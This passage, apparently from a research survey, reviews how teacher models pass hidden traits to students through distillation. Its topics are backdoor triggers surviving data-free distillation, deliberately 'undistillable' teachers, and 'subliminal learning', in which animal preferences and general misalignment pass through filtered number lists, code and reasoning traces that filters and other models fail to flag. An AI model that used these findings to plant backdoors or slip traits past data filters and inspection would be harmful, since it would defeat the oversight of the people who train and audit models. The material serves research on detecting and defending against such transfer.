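When Nayak and colleagues gave a teacher photographs of house numbers, the teacher supplied only the labels. A language model that writes the transfer set supplies both the inputs and the labels, because each token it samples is the hard label for its own position and part of the input at every later position. If the teacher continues "412," with "87", the student learns to predict "87" after "412," and then learns what to predict after "412, 87". The teacher's tendencies can therefore affect both the contexts the student is trained on and what it learns to do in them. The number-sequence experiments of 2025 use the same arrangement.

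## Unwanted behavior passed on through substitute inputs, 2021–2025

Most experiments so far have aimed to pass a teacher's abilities on to a student. By 2023, researchers had found that students can also pick up unwanted behavior, even when the training inputs have no visible connection to it.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor handles ordinary inputs correctly, but gives an output an attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For example, it might recognize trucks as well as any other model, yet classify every picture with a small grid in one corner as a frog. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, asked what happens when someone distills such a model without the original data.

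The backdoor can transfer to a student that never sees the trigger because, as with noise and digits, matching the teacher on one kind of image also constrains what the student does with others. Transfer isn't guaranteed, since a student could match the teacher on every training input and still ignore the trigger.

Hong and colleagues used ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different trigger. The teachers all scored above 90% on ordinary images, and each trigger worked on at least 94% of test images. Each student trained on one of four kinds of input: 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images without triggers, images from Micaelli and Storkey's disagreement-seeking generator, images from contrastive inversion, or Asano and Saeed's patches of a single photograph. None of the triggers transferred to students trained on the real images. In students trained on substitute inputs, three to eight of the ten triggers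 worked on more than 90% of test images, depending on the method.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, then the trigger's success rate, the share of triggered test images that the student assigns to the attacker's class. These students were half as wide as their teachers, so they could not have started from the same weights.

| Training inputs | Trigger | Student | Student, with defense |
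|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Grid | 74.6 / 4.3% | – |
| Real images | Watermark | 77.5 / 11.1% | – |
| Disagreement-seeking generator | Grid | 71.9 / 96.9% | 68.3 / 0.7% |
| Disagreement-seeking generator | Watermark | 82.7 / 93.9% | 78.2 / 22.5% |
| Contrastive inversion | Square | 88.3 / 95.9% | 83.2 / 6.0% |
| Contrastive inversion | Watermark | 89.1 / 99.0% | 79.8 / 8.0% |
| Patches of one photograph | Grid | 79.8 / 99.6% | 78.2 / 14.5% |
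| Patches of one photograph | Watermark | 82.3 / 100% | 62.3 / 21.8% |

Transfer was common but hard to predict. The square trigger worked on 95.9% of images after contrastive inversion but on only 37.8% with the disagreement-seeking generator. With that generator, three triggers that spread across the whole picture had success rates between 0% and 17.5%. Hong and colleagues concluded that spread-out triggers tend not to transfer, but the watermark, which they also describe as distributed, transferred with all three methods. When they replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the grid's success rate fell from 96.9% to 4.6%, about the same as with real images. On a traffic-sign dataset, however, every trigger they tried transferred.

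### How the student learns a trigger it was never shown

A generator trained to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree can find the trigger without being shown it. Suppose the teacher gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "frog", and the student gives 0.8 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 0.04. Adding the trigger for "frog" to the picture changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99. The student hasn't learned to respond to the trigger, so its probabilities stay the same and the divergence rises to 1.54. Training the generator to increase the divergence can therefore push its images toward the trigger, and the student then learns the teacher's response to them.

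This argument shows only that the generator can find the trigger, since its small steps may not lead there. According to Hong and colleagues, the same search takes place in contrastive inversion, whose better-looking images gave no protection. Contrastive inversion may also pick up the trigger in a second way, because it matches the teacher's stored batch-normalization statistics. A tenth of these teachers' training images contained the trigger, so the statistics partly describe triggered images.

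Neither route explains the transfer through the photograph. Its patches were made without the teacher, so the information about the backdoor must have come from the soft labels. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher's predictions are uncertain for many of these patches, and that some patches activate the same units as the trigger. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's logits for triggered images from those for clean images, then applied it to the logits for the patches. It flagged three to four times as many patches when the teacher's trigger was the watermark as when the trigger was one that had failed to transfer.

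That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only two triggers. The teacher also assigns nearly all triggered images to one class, so the classifier may partly have detected that class rather than the trigger. The same test was inconclusive for synthesized images. Hong and colleagues add that heavily distorting a photograph can produce something like the watermark, which looks like random noise, but is less likely to produce a small grid. Yet the grid also transferred almost perfectly through the patches, so the inputs may not need to closely resemble the trigger.

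### Keeping the trigger out

Their defense has two parts. The first shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers. A trigger acts through only a few channels, so its effect often survives the shuffling, while the features of ordinary objects usually don't. An image that keeps its predicted class is therefore suspicious. The method steers the generator away from such images or, if the set of images is fixed, gives the suspicious ones less weight in training. Late in training, the second part searches for one small change that alters the student's output on most images, and trains the student to ignore it.

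For the watermark and the disagreement-seeking generator, an unselected shuffle alone lowered the success rate from 93.9% to 57.0%, the defense's second part alone lowered it to 44.1%, and both together lowered it to 22.5%. In the table, the defense reduces accuracy by 1.6 to 20 points. Some loss is hard to avoid because, without the original data, it is difficult to tell which of the teacher's features serve the real task.

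*DHBE* (2023), which uses data-free distillation to clean a backdoored model, identifies the same problem. Adversarial distillation pushes the student to match the teacher across the entire input space, including on inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the method adds a constraint meant to keep the student from learning the backdoor.

### Teachers that are harmful to imitate

The owner of a model may want imitation to fail. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained what they called nasty teachers, which are about as accurate as normal ones but make their students worse. A nasty teacher N minimizes

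cross-entropy(N, true label) − ω · τ² · KL(N ‖ A),

where A is a normally trained network with fixed weights, τ is the temperature at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two networks, and ω sets the balance. The first term keeps the correct class on top. The second rewards outputs that differ from a normal network's, which in practice means high probabilities for a few wrong classes.

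Suppose a nasty teacher gives a picture of a bird a probability of 0.50 for "bird" and 0.45 for "truck". The teacher classifies the picture correctly, but a student whose probabilities are each off by 0.03 can end up with 0.47 for "bird" and 0.48 for "truck", and so classify it as a truck.

Nasty teachers also harmed students trained on synthesized images. With DAFL, whose generator needs no real images, a ResNet-18 student reached 92.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when taught by a normal ResNet-34 and 86.15% when taught by a nasty one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.06% and 65.67%. The nasty teachers' own accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the normal teachers on both datasets.

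In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) found a simple way around the protection when the student has real images. They raised the temperature to 50 or more, which makes the false peaks less prominent, and mixed the result with the true labels. The table covers ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-100.

| Student | Ordinary training | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, higher temperature |
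|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58.38% | 62.35% | 58.62% | 61.21% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 71.01% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 74.04% |

Nasty teachers are often cited as evidence that students learn a teacher's false similarities between classes. The stronger support is ShuffleNetV2's eight-point loss of accuracy, especially because flattening the false peaks recovered it. The 3.15% accuracy is poor evidence because it is close to guessing and looks more like failed training than a faithful copy. Both papers measured accuracy, but a direct test would compare which wrong classes the teacher and student rate most likely.

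The remedy recovered less accuracy without real images. With DAFL on CIFAR-10, Jandial and colleagues raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 41.79% to 52.96% and ShuffleNetV2's from 70.04% to 76.29%.

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, retested the nasty teachers using a stricter standard. They call a teacher undistillable only if no distillation method produces a better student than label smoothing. In each of the six teacher–student pairs they tried, at least one of seven methods beat label smoothing, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. The smallest gain could be luck, since Ye and colleagues took the best of seven attempts.

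A stronger proposed protection trains the teacher to give nearly the same output for every image of a class. The soft label then contains little information beyond the class, and none of the seven methods beat label smoothing, though some came within 0.1 points. However, the baseline student has the true labels. Someone without labeled data could still gain a lot from a teacher that meets this standard, because its predicted classes are useful on their own.

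Recent work on language models is divided on how well distillation can be prevented. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports making versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B undistillable by adjusting the teacher. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop, and that defenses should be tested against students that adapt to them. Earlier work on nasty teachers supports the second point, because changing the temperature undid most of the protection.

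### Adversarial weaknesses, bias and traces of the training data

Students can also inherit their teachers' adversarial weaknesses without the original data. Students trained on Micaelli and Storkey's generated images matched their teachers' decision boundaries more closely than students distilled on real images. Micaelli and Storkey presented this as a success, but it also means that teacher and student shared many of the same weaknesses.

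Most other work on inherited properties used real images from the task. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, made adversarial images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher. These images fooled an independently trained ResNet-18 in 44.2% of cases and a student of that teacher in 48% to 52%. The increase was small and disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network.

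Their evidence is stronger for a harmless property. They trained a teacher to ignore changes in color, then distilled it using pictures without such changes. The student gave the same answer before and after a color change 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an independent network. The gain shrank considerably when the teacher had not learned to ignore color changes, so the student had become less sensitive to them by learning from the teacher's outputs on unchanged pictures.

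In another of their experiments, the teacher classified faces by gender and was less accurate for one racial group. The student's dataset was chosen so that training on it without a teacher gave roughly equal accuracy across groups. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but helped the group the teacher was less accurate for less than the others, which made the student unfair. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) likewise found that distillation affects some classes much more than others. In both cases, the students trained on the kind of images where the bias appears, not on substitute inputs.

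Evidence is mixed on whether students inherit a teacher's resistance to adversarial images. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that students could acquire most of a robust teacher's resistance from clean images alone. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) found that copies of robust models were more robust than copies of ordinary ones. However, *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and adds a loss term that aligns the two networks' input gradients.

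A teacher's outputs can also contain information about particular training images. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether a picture of a red parrot had been in a teacher's training set, using only the teacher's outputs on ten other pictures, eight of which weren't of birds. Many had similar red hues, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot scored them as slightly more birdlike. This difference let the researchers answer correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

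The attack required thousands of comparison models and worked well only for some training images. It leaked a fact about the training data rather than a behavior, but someone inspecting those ten pictures and their labels would have had no reason to think of a parrot.

### How close this comes to trait transfer

The students distilled from patches of a photograph are the nearest precedent for the owl experiment. They acquired an unwanted behavior that ordinary tests would miss, from inputs that neither contained the trigger nor came from the teacher. But the backdoor acts through the same ten class probabilities that the student was training to match. A patch that slightly resembles the trigger gets a slightly higher probability of "frog", and the student learns that directly. In the owl experiment, by contrast, the student trains on numbers, and its choice of animal changes.

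The students in Hong and colleagues' experiments also received the teacher's full soft labels. Backdoors seem to transfer less readily when language models learn from text alone. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), standard backdoors worked only about 20% of the time even in the teachers, and less than 6% of the time in students distilled on ordinary instructions.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), number sequences passed knowledge associated with a benchmark from teacher to student, but not a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests. The paper's explanation is that a broad property shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions in a text, whereas a backdoor leaves them unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. If so, a general preference for owls should pass through number lists more easily than hidden triggers, which researchers had studied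 first.

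## The 2025 finding that number sequences transmit traits

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preference for a particular animal by training on lists of numbers. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

### The number-sequence experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure in four steps:

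1. A system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then answers requests such as to continue "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. The student starts as the same model without the system prompt. It trains on the remaining requests and replies, learning to predict the teacher's tokens.
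4. The experimenters ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count the answers that contain "cat".

The number sequences look unremarkable. In a replication for *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a small Gemma model with an owl prompt was asked to continue the sequence 988, 86, 218, 192, 483. It replied with those five numbers in two different orders. The student model in that study trained on 30,000 such replies.

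Fine-tuning on numbers can change a model's answers even when the teacher has no special preference. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) therefore count a preference as transferred only if the student names the teacher's preferred animal more often than both the original model and a control model trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's service. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't easily tell why its models gave stronger results. Students sometimes elaborated on the animal's name, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*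 notes that a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its least favorite animal, so training has not just made the word more likely in every context.

Results from replications with open-weight models vary widely. Most replications use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. A number called the rank determines how complex the correction can be. At rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues used, Nief and colleagues raised the share of Qwen's answers that named the wolf from a baseline of 8.9% to 20.8%, and at rank 32 the share reached 50.4%. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 named the target animal almost 100% of the time after training. Morgulis and Hewitt tried four models with prompted teachers and saw meaningful transfer in only one. Counting only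 answers that contain the animal's exact name also adds some error, since students of a wolf-loving teacher often answer "wolverine".

### Code, reasoning traces and misalignment

Cloud and colleagues also had teachers write computer code and step-by-step reasoning on unrelated problems. Students picked up the trait from these outputs too, even after filtering, according to Brockers and colleagues' summary of the results. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, number lists gave the strongest effect, and a teacher could also acquire its preference through fine-tuning instead of a system prompt.

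The more worrying trait was misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can produce it. A model trained only on insecure code, for instance, may endorse extremist politics. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report that Cloud and colleagues' students inherited misalignment from the numbers, code and reasoning traces of a teacher trained this way. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, covered the finding for Live Science under a headline that quotes a violent answer. Morgulis and Hewitt describe the students' misalignment as statistically significant but modest. It also makes the students worse in general rather than giving them a specific aim.

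Askin and colleagues then separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. They made teachers misaligned by training them on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and trained students on harmless prompts in three ways. Some students trained on the teacher's text and others on its full next-token distributions for that text. The rest used on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token they had sampled. Misalignment transferred in all three cases, so a student can become misaligned without training on anything the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation transferred about as much misalignment as the full distributions did, and more than the teacher's text alone.

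Using the same teacher with different data, such as math problems, changed the amount of misalignment, but the teacher still determined which kinds of request produced the most. This makes it harder to attribute the misalignment to a few harmful sentences that a filter missed.

### No visible trace, and no transfer to other models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the number lists by asking other language models to examine the data and by placing hundreds or thousands of examples in a model's prompt. Neither method identified the animal. The prompt test is especially informative because the model received the same kind of data that changes a student's preference in training. Morgulis and Hewitt likewise describe the data as innocuous to human observers.

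*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also found no usable sign of the animal in the original model's activations or gradients computed on numbers from prompted teachers.

The lists must still differ statistically from ordinary ones, or training on them would have no special effect. The difference could have a meaning that these tests were too weak to detect. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. But a model from another family would probably know that saying too, and could learn the preference from the same lists.

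Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts this result but reports some transfer in its own later experiments. The original null result is good evidence against an obvious code that any model can decode, but it doesn't rule out an association too weak for the experiment to detect.

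### A digit classifier that learns through extra outputs

Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small digit classifier, the one with auxiliary outputs from the start of this account of distillation. It connects their finding directly to distillation on noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, as follows:

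1. Create a network with 784 inputs, one per pixel, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits and three have no meaning.
2. Make two copies with identical random weights, the teacher and the student.
3. Train the teacher on 50,000 handwritten digits for five epochs, using only its ten digit outputs.
4. Show the teacher 60,000 images of uniform random noise.
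5. Train the student for five epochs to match the teacher's three extra outputs on that noise.
6. Test the student's digit outputs on 10,000 real digits.

The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The three extra outputs pass through a softmax, so they sum to one and give only two independent numbers per noise image.

Using more extra outputs or more noise images can improve the student's accuracy. Brockers and colleagues reached about 83% with a single extra output when they trained the student with a squared loss on many noise images. When they limited it to 1,000 noise images per epoch, accuracy leveled off at about 29% however many extra outputs they added.

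In earlier work by Papamakarios and by Nayak and colleagues, students trained on noise learned to match the teacher's digit probabilities, whereas these students classify digits using outputs that received no training.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Brockers and colleagues derive a version for a squared loss. Let θ be the initial weights that teacher and student share, written as one long vector, and let θ + Δ be the teacher's weights after its training. For an input x, f(x, θ) stands for the outputs that the student has to match. J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ, with one row per output and one column per weight. If Δ is small,

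f(x, θ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ) + JΔ.

The student starts at θ, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. With a loss of half the squared difference, the gradient is −JᵀJΔ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the student by

ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so this holds for any input, including noise and requests for numbers. With several inputs, the terms add up. The result is zero only if JΔ = 0, which means the teacher's training did not change, to first order, the outputs the student is matching.

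The same result applies to the teacher's task. Suppose the teacher took one small gradient step to reduce its loss on digits, so that Δ points along the negative gradient of that loss. Because the student's step has a non-negative inner product with Δ, it lowers the student's digit loss or leaves it unchanged, to first order.

A network with two weights, w and c, illustrates this. Its extra output is wx and its class output is cwx. Both weights start at 1, and training moves the teacher's to 1.2 and 1.1, so Δ = (0.2, 0.1). The student then trains on x = 2, matching only the extra output. J is (2, 0) and JΔ is 0.4, so with η = 0.1 the student's step is (0.08, 0).

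| | w | c | Extra output at x = 2 | Class output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Teacher | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Student after one step | 1.08 | 1 | 2.16 | 5.4 |

The student's class output has moved toward the teacher's on an input it never saw, through an output it never trained.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. In the example, c stays at 1, so even a student that matches the extra output perfectly reaches only 6 at x = 5, compared with the teacher's 6.6. In a large network, the step may also be almost perpendicular to Δ and change the trait very little.

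It also covers only the first step. After that, the student has different weights and J changes, so later steps could undo the gain. Kitkana and Arora checked this in the digit classifier by comparing the gradient for matching the extra outputs, g_d, with the gradient for classifying digits, g_t, throughout training. Their inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

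This slight alignment turned out to be essential. Whenever the inner product was positive, Kitkana and Arora replaced the student's gradient with

g_d − (g_d · g_t / ‖g_t‖²) g_t,

which removes the part that would improve digit classification. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, about the same as guessing. Computing g_t requires labeled digits, so this is a test of the explanation rather than a general defense. A defense from earlier work, which penalizes the student for moving away from its initial outputs early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

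If the student has different starting weights, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose the student in the example starts with w = 3. Its extra output at x = 2 is 6, so training it to match the teacher's 2.4 lowers w, although the teacher's training had raised w. The student might still learn the trait from other inputs or over many steps, but that would need a different explanation.

The theorem also doesn't fully match the main number experiment, where the teacher has a system prompt but the same weights as its student, so Δ is zero. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired their preference through fine-tuning. Applying it to a prompted teacher requires assuming that some small change in weights would imitate the effect of the prompt. The student also trains on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's probabilities, so its gradient matches the soft-label gradient only on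 average, and filtering the replies can shift that average.

### Transfer through a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a student can receive even less information from the teacher than in on-policy distillation. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write lists of numbers or invented words for a judge to score. The judge was the same base model as the student, but a system prompt or fine-tuning had given it a preference for one animal. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and the judge gave each list a single score, the log-probability it assigned to that list. Training then made the lists with above-average scores more likely, without showing the student any text from the judge.

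Most of what a student learns this way, such as how to format a list, has nothing to do with the animal. To isolate the preference, Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same initial weights and prompts but a judge with a different favorite, such as tigers instead of elephants. They then compared how far each student's preference had moved toward one animal or the other.

They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students' lists were often invalid. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, and one more narrowly missed that threshold. These 18 were 12 of the 22 combinations with invented words and six of the 24 with numbers. The number lists are the cleaner test because judges tended to favor invented words that shared letters with their animal's name.

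With numbers, the judges' preferences showed up as a slight bias toward larger or smaller values. The bias was unrelated to the animals' real sizes, and it mostly remained when the prompt told the judge to hate the animal instead of loving it. So much of the signal seems to come simply from having the animal's name in the prompt. Transfer occurred in five of six tested combinations with "love" and in three with "hate".

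The effects were small, typically a difference of about 7% between the paired students in the relative probability of the two animals' names. In several combinations, the student's actual answers didn't measurably change. But Kim and Choi found good evidence that the judge's preference caused the shift. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the transfer disappeared. They also found that students could acquire undesirable dispositions from judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. With judges from a different model family, they detected no transfer of animal preferences.

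## Whether teacher and student must share a starting point

Papamakarios's student learned to recognize digits by training on noise, although it shared no weights with its teacher, and most students in the data-free experiments also started from random weights. But Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through number lists between models with independent initial weights. Either trait transfer needs something that ordinary distillation doesn't, or the effect between unrelated models was too weak for them to detect. Later experiments give some support to both explanations.

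The one-step theorem requires teacher and student to have the same weights when fine-tuning begins, after pretraining. Two models that start pretraining with identical random weights but are trained on the same text in a different order can have quite different weights by then, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Students of untrained teachers

In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) tested what a student can learn from an untrained teacher with random weights. The student had the same architecture and learned to match the teacher's outputs on photographs, without labels or distortions. To measure the quality of the student's features, the researchers froze the student and trained a single linear layer on top to predict the true classes. The table shows that layer's accuracy for a VGG-11.

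| Photographs | From raw pixels | From the untrained teacher's features | From the student's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.02% | 36.55% | 51.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.07% | 12.05% | 26.62% |
| STL-10 (10 classes, few labels) | 31.51% | 24.67% | 46.20% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.28% | 5.25% | 12.88% |

The teacher had never seen a picture, so the improvement must come from the training process and the photographs. To find out whether it mattered where the student started, Sarnthein and colleagues mixed the teacher's weights with fresh random ones:

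student's starting weights = ((1 − α) · teacher's weights + α · new random weights) / √(α² + (1 − α)²).

The denominator keeps the spread of the weights constant. Results were similar for every α from 0 to 0.6 and got worse above that, but even a student with unrelated weights (α = 1) had considerably better features than its teacher. In most of the experiments α was about 10⁻¹⁰, so the student started as an almost perfect match to the teacher. It still moved a long way and settled on a different solution, which matched the teacher less well but had better features. A student that starts near its teacher can therefore do better for reasons unrelated to what the teacher has learned.

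The improvement disappeared when the student trained on Gaussian noise, no matter how many noise images it was given. So students in the digit experiments probably learn to recognize digits because of what the teacher learned from real digits, rather than because matching any network on noise improves their features.

### Shared output heads with different hidden layers

Brockers and colleagues tested which weights the teacher and student must share, using the digit classifier with a class head and an auxiliary head. The standard version has two hidden layers of 256 units and ten auxiliary outputs. The researchers replaced some of the student's weights with new random ones, then trained the student for five epochs of 60 steps, with 1,000 new noise images at each step. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

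| Weights replaced in the student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's as the number of auxiliary outputs grows |
| First hidden layer, second, or both | Lower, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | No better than guessing, with any number of auxiliary outputs |

A small example shows why the heads matter. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and an image of a 7 gives the teacher activations of (2, 0). The class head uses the first activation as the logit for "7" and the second as the logit for "3". The auxiliary head outputs the sum of the activations and the first minus the second, so both outputs equal 2. A student with the same auxiliary head can match them only by producing (2, 0), whatever its earlier layers are, and its class head then predicts "7". If the student's second auxiliary output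 is instead the second activation minus the first, the student must produce (0, 2) to match, and the same class head predicts "3".

In the example, two outputs fully determine two activations, but in the standard network ten outputs give much less information about 256 activations. This is presumably why students with new hidden layers need more auxiliary outputs. If the student's auxiliary head doesn't match the teacher's, training can move it back toward the teacher's. The student's class head isn't trained, so any mismatch there remains, although small ones do little harm.

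The student's hidden layers don't even need the same design as the teacher's. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher still learned, and so did a convolutional network with a similar number of weights. The convolutional student trained on Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image, because independent random pixels don't reliably activate convolutional features. But students whose first hidden layer was too narrow couldn't match the teacher, and very wide ones mostly overfitted to the noise. The student's accuracy also fell faster than the teacher's as the number of classes grew.

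Each auxiliary output adds one projection of the teacher's hidden layer, and each noise image gives the student the values of those projections at one more point, so adding more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. As a result, accuracy with a single auxiliary output peaked at about 83% and then declined as noise images were added, while accuracy with a limited number of noise images stopped at about 29%.

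Sharing every weight at the start doesn't guarantee that the student will learn, either. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer, the teacher remained accurate but the student eventually failed. The teacher's class head had moved away from its starting weights, and noisy gradients had moved the student's auxiliary head away from its own. Freezing the auxiliary head made the student's decline much slower, but its accuracy still dropped severely when they froze only the class head.

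They conclude that compatible heads matter and shared hidden weights are unnecessary. This greatly narrows the requirement, since the two heads make up only about 2% of the standard network. But independently initialized networks would not share those heads, so the result doesn't show that digit reading can transfer between two unrelated networks in this way.

### What shared weights add during training

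*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reaches a stricter conclusion about the same kind of network, calling shared initialization "a strict prerequisite". Its derivation resembles the one-step theorem but follows the student's digit logits instead of its weights. With one class logit and one auxiliary output, the logit moves the right way if the product of two numbers is positive. The first number describes how the student's training on noise affects its logit for a digit. The second describes how the teacher's training on that digit affected its auxiliary output for noise. Shared starting weights make the two numbers equal, so their product can't be negative. With different starting weights, the student's number might be −0.5 and the teacher's 0.4, so the product would be −0.2 and the logit would move the wrong way.

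The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee transfer when the teacher and student have different weights, but it doesn't rule it out either. Brockers and colleagues found that students with new hidden layers, which lack this guarantee at first, can still learn the teacher's representation over many steps.

Kitkana and Arora studied training after the first step when all the weights are shared. The gradients for matching the auxiliary outputs and for reading digits were most closely aligned early in training, when the student's loss on digits also fell fastest. The researchers could remove the part of the gradient that helped with digits without hindering the matching because the two gradients were nearly perpendicular on average. To first order, the removal multiplies progress on matching by 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. At the average cosine of 0.0075, that factor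 is 0.99994.

Kitkana and Arora tested an early penalty as a defense. It reduced the alignment at first, but digit learning sped up again as the penalty weakened. Teacher and student started from the same weights in all 100 runs, so the study explains how a shared start can help over many steps but doesn't test whether students need one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Brockers and colleagues suggest that number tokens might act like the auxiliary head and animal tokens like the class head. Models from the same family often place tokens in similar positions relative to one another, so their output layers might be compatible even if their hidden layers differ. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that its explanation for language models failed in the digit classifier. The student's accuracy stayed near 10% when it could change only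 its biases, which is the closest equivalent to adding a steering vector.

### Language models with different pretraining

Tang and colleagues tested this question directly on small language models, mainly variants of Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and OLMo-1B (about a billion). These are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and a student trained on 10,000 of them. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the preference. The researchers then measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name in similar sentences.

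Pairs of models differed in their initial random weights, their pretraining text, the order of that text, their size or their architecture. Three published Pythia models were mislabeled as having different initial weights. After the first training step, their weights exactly matched the original model's, apparently because of a reset, so Tang and colleagues trained replacements.

They expected transfer between different models to appear under only some training settings, so an average could hide it. They instead counted what they call exceedances. For each pair of models and each animal, they found the highest probability that any control student gave the animal, then counted the other students that exceeded it. For example, if the highest control probability for "dog" is 2% and 90 of 300 students exceed it, there are 90 exceedances. To test whether chance could explain the count, they randomly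 swapped the control label with the labels of students trained under the same settings and counted again. If the teachers' preferences had no effect, the real count should be similar to the counts after shuffling.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above the highest control | Median gain among them, in points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
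| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
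| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, the count was higher than in any of 20,000 shuffles. For Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, 5,010 students exceeded the highest control, while 95% of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer. This is strong evidence that some preference can pass between separately pretrained models. The transfer is also specific to the right animal. In one set of cross-model tests, Pythia-160M's probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1.

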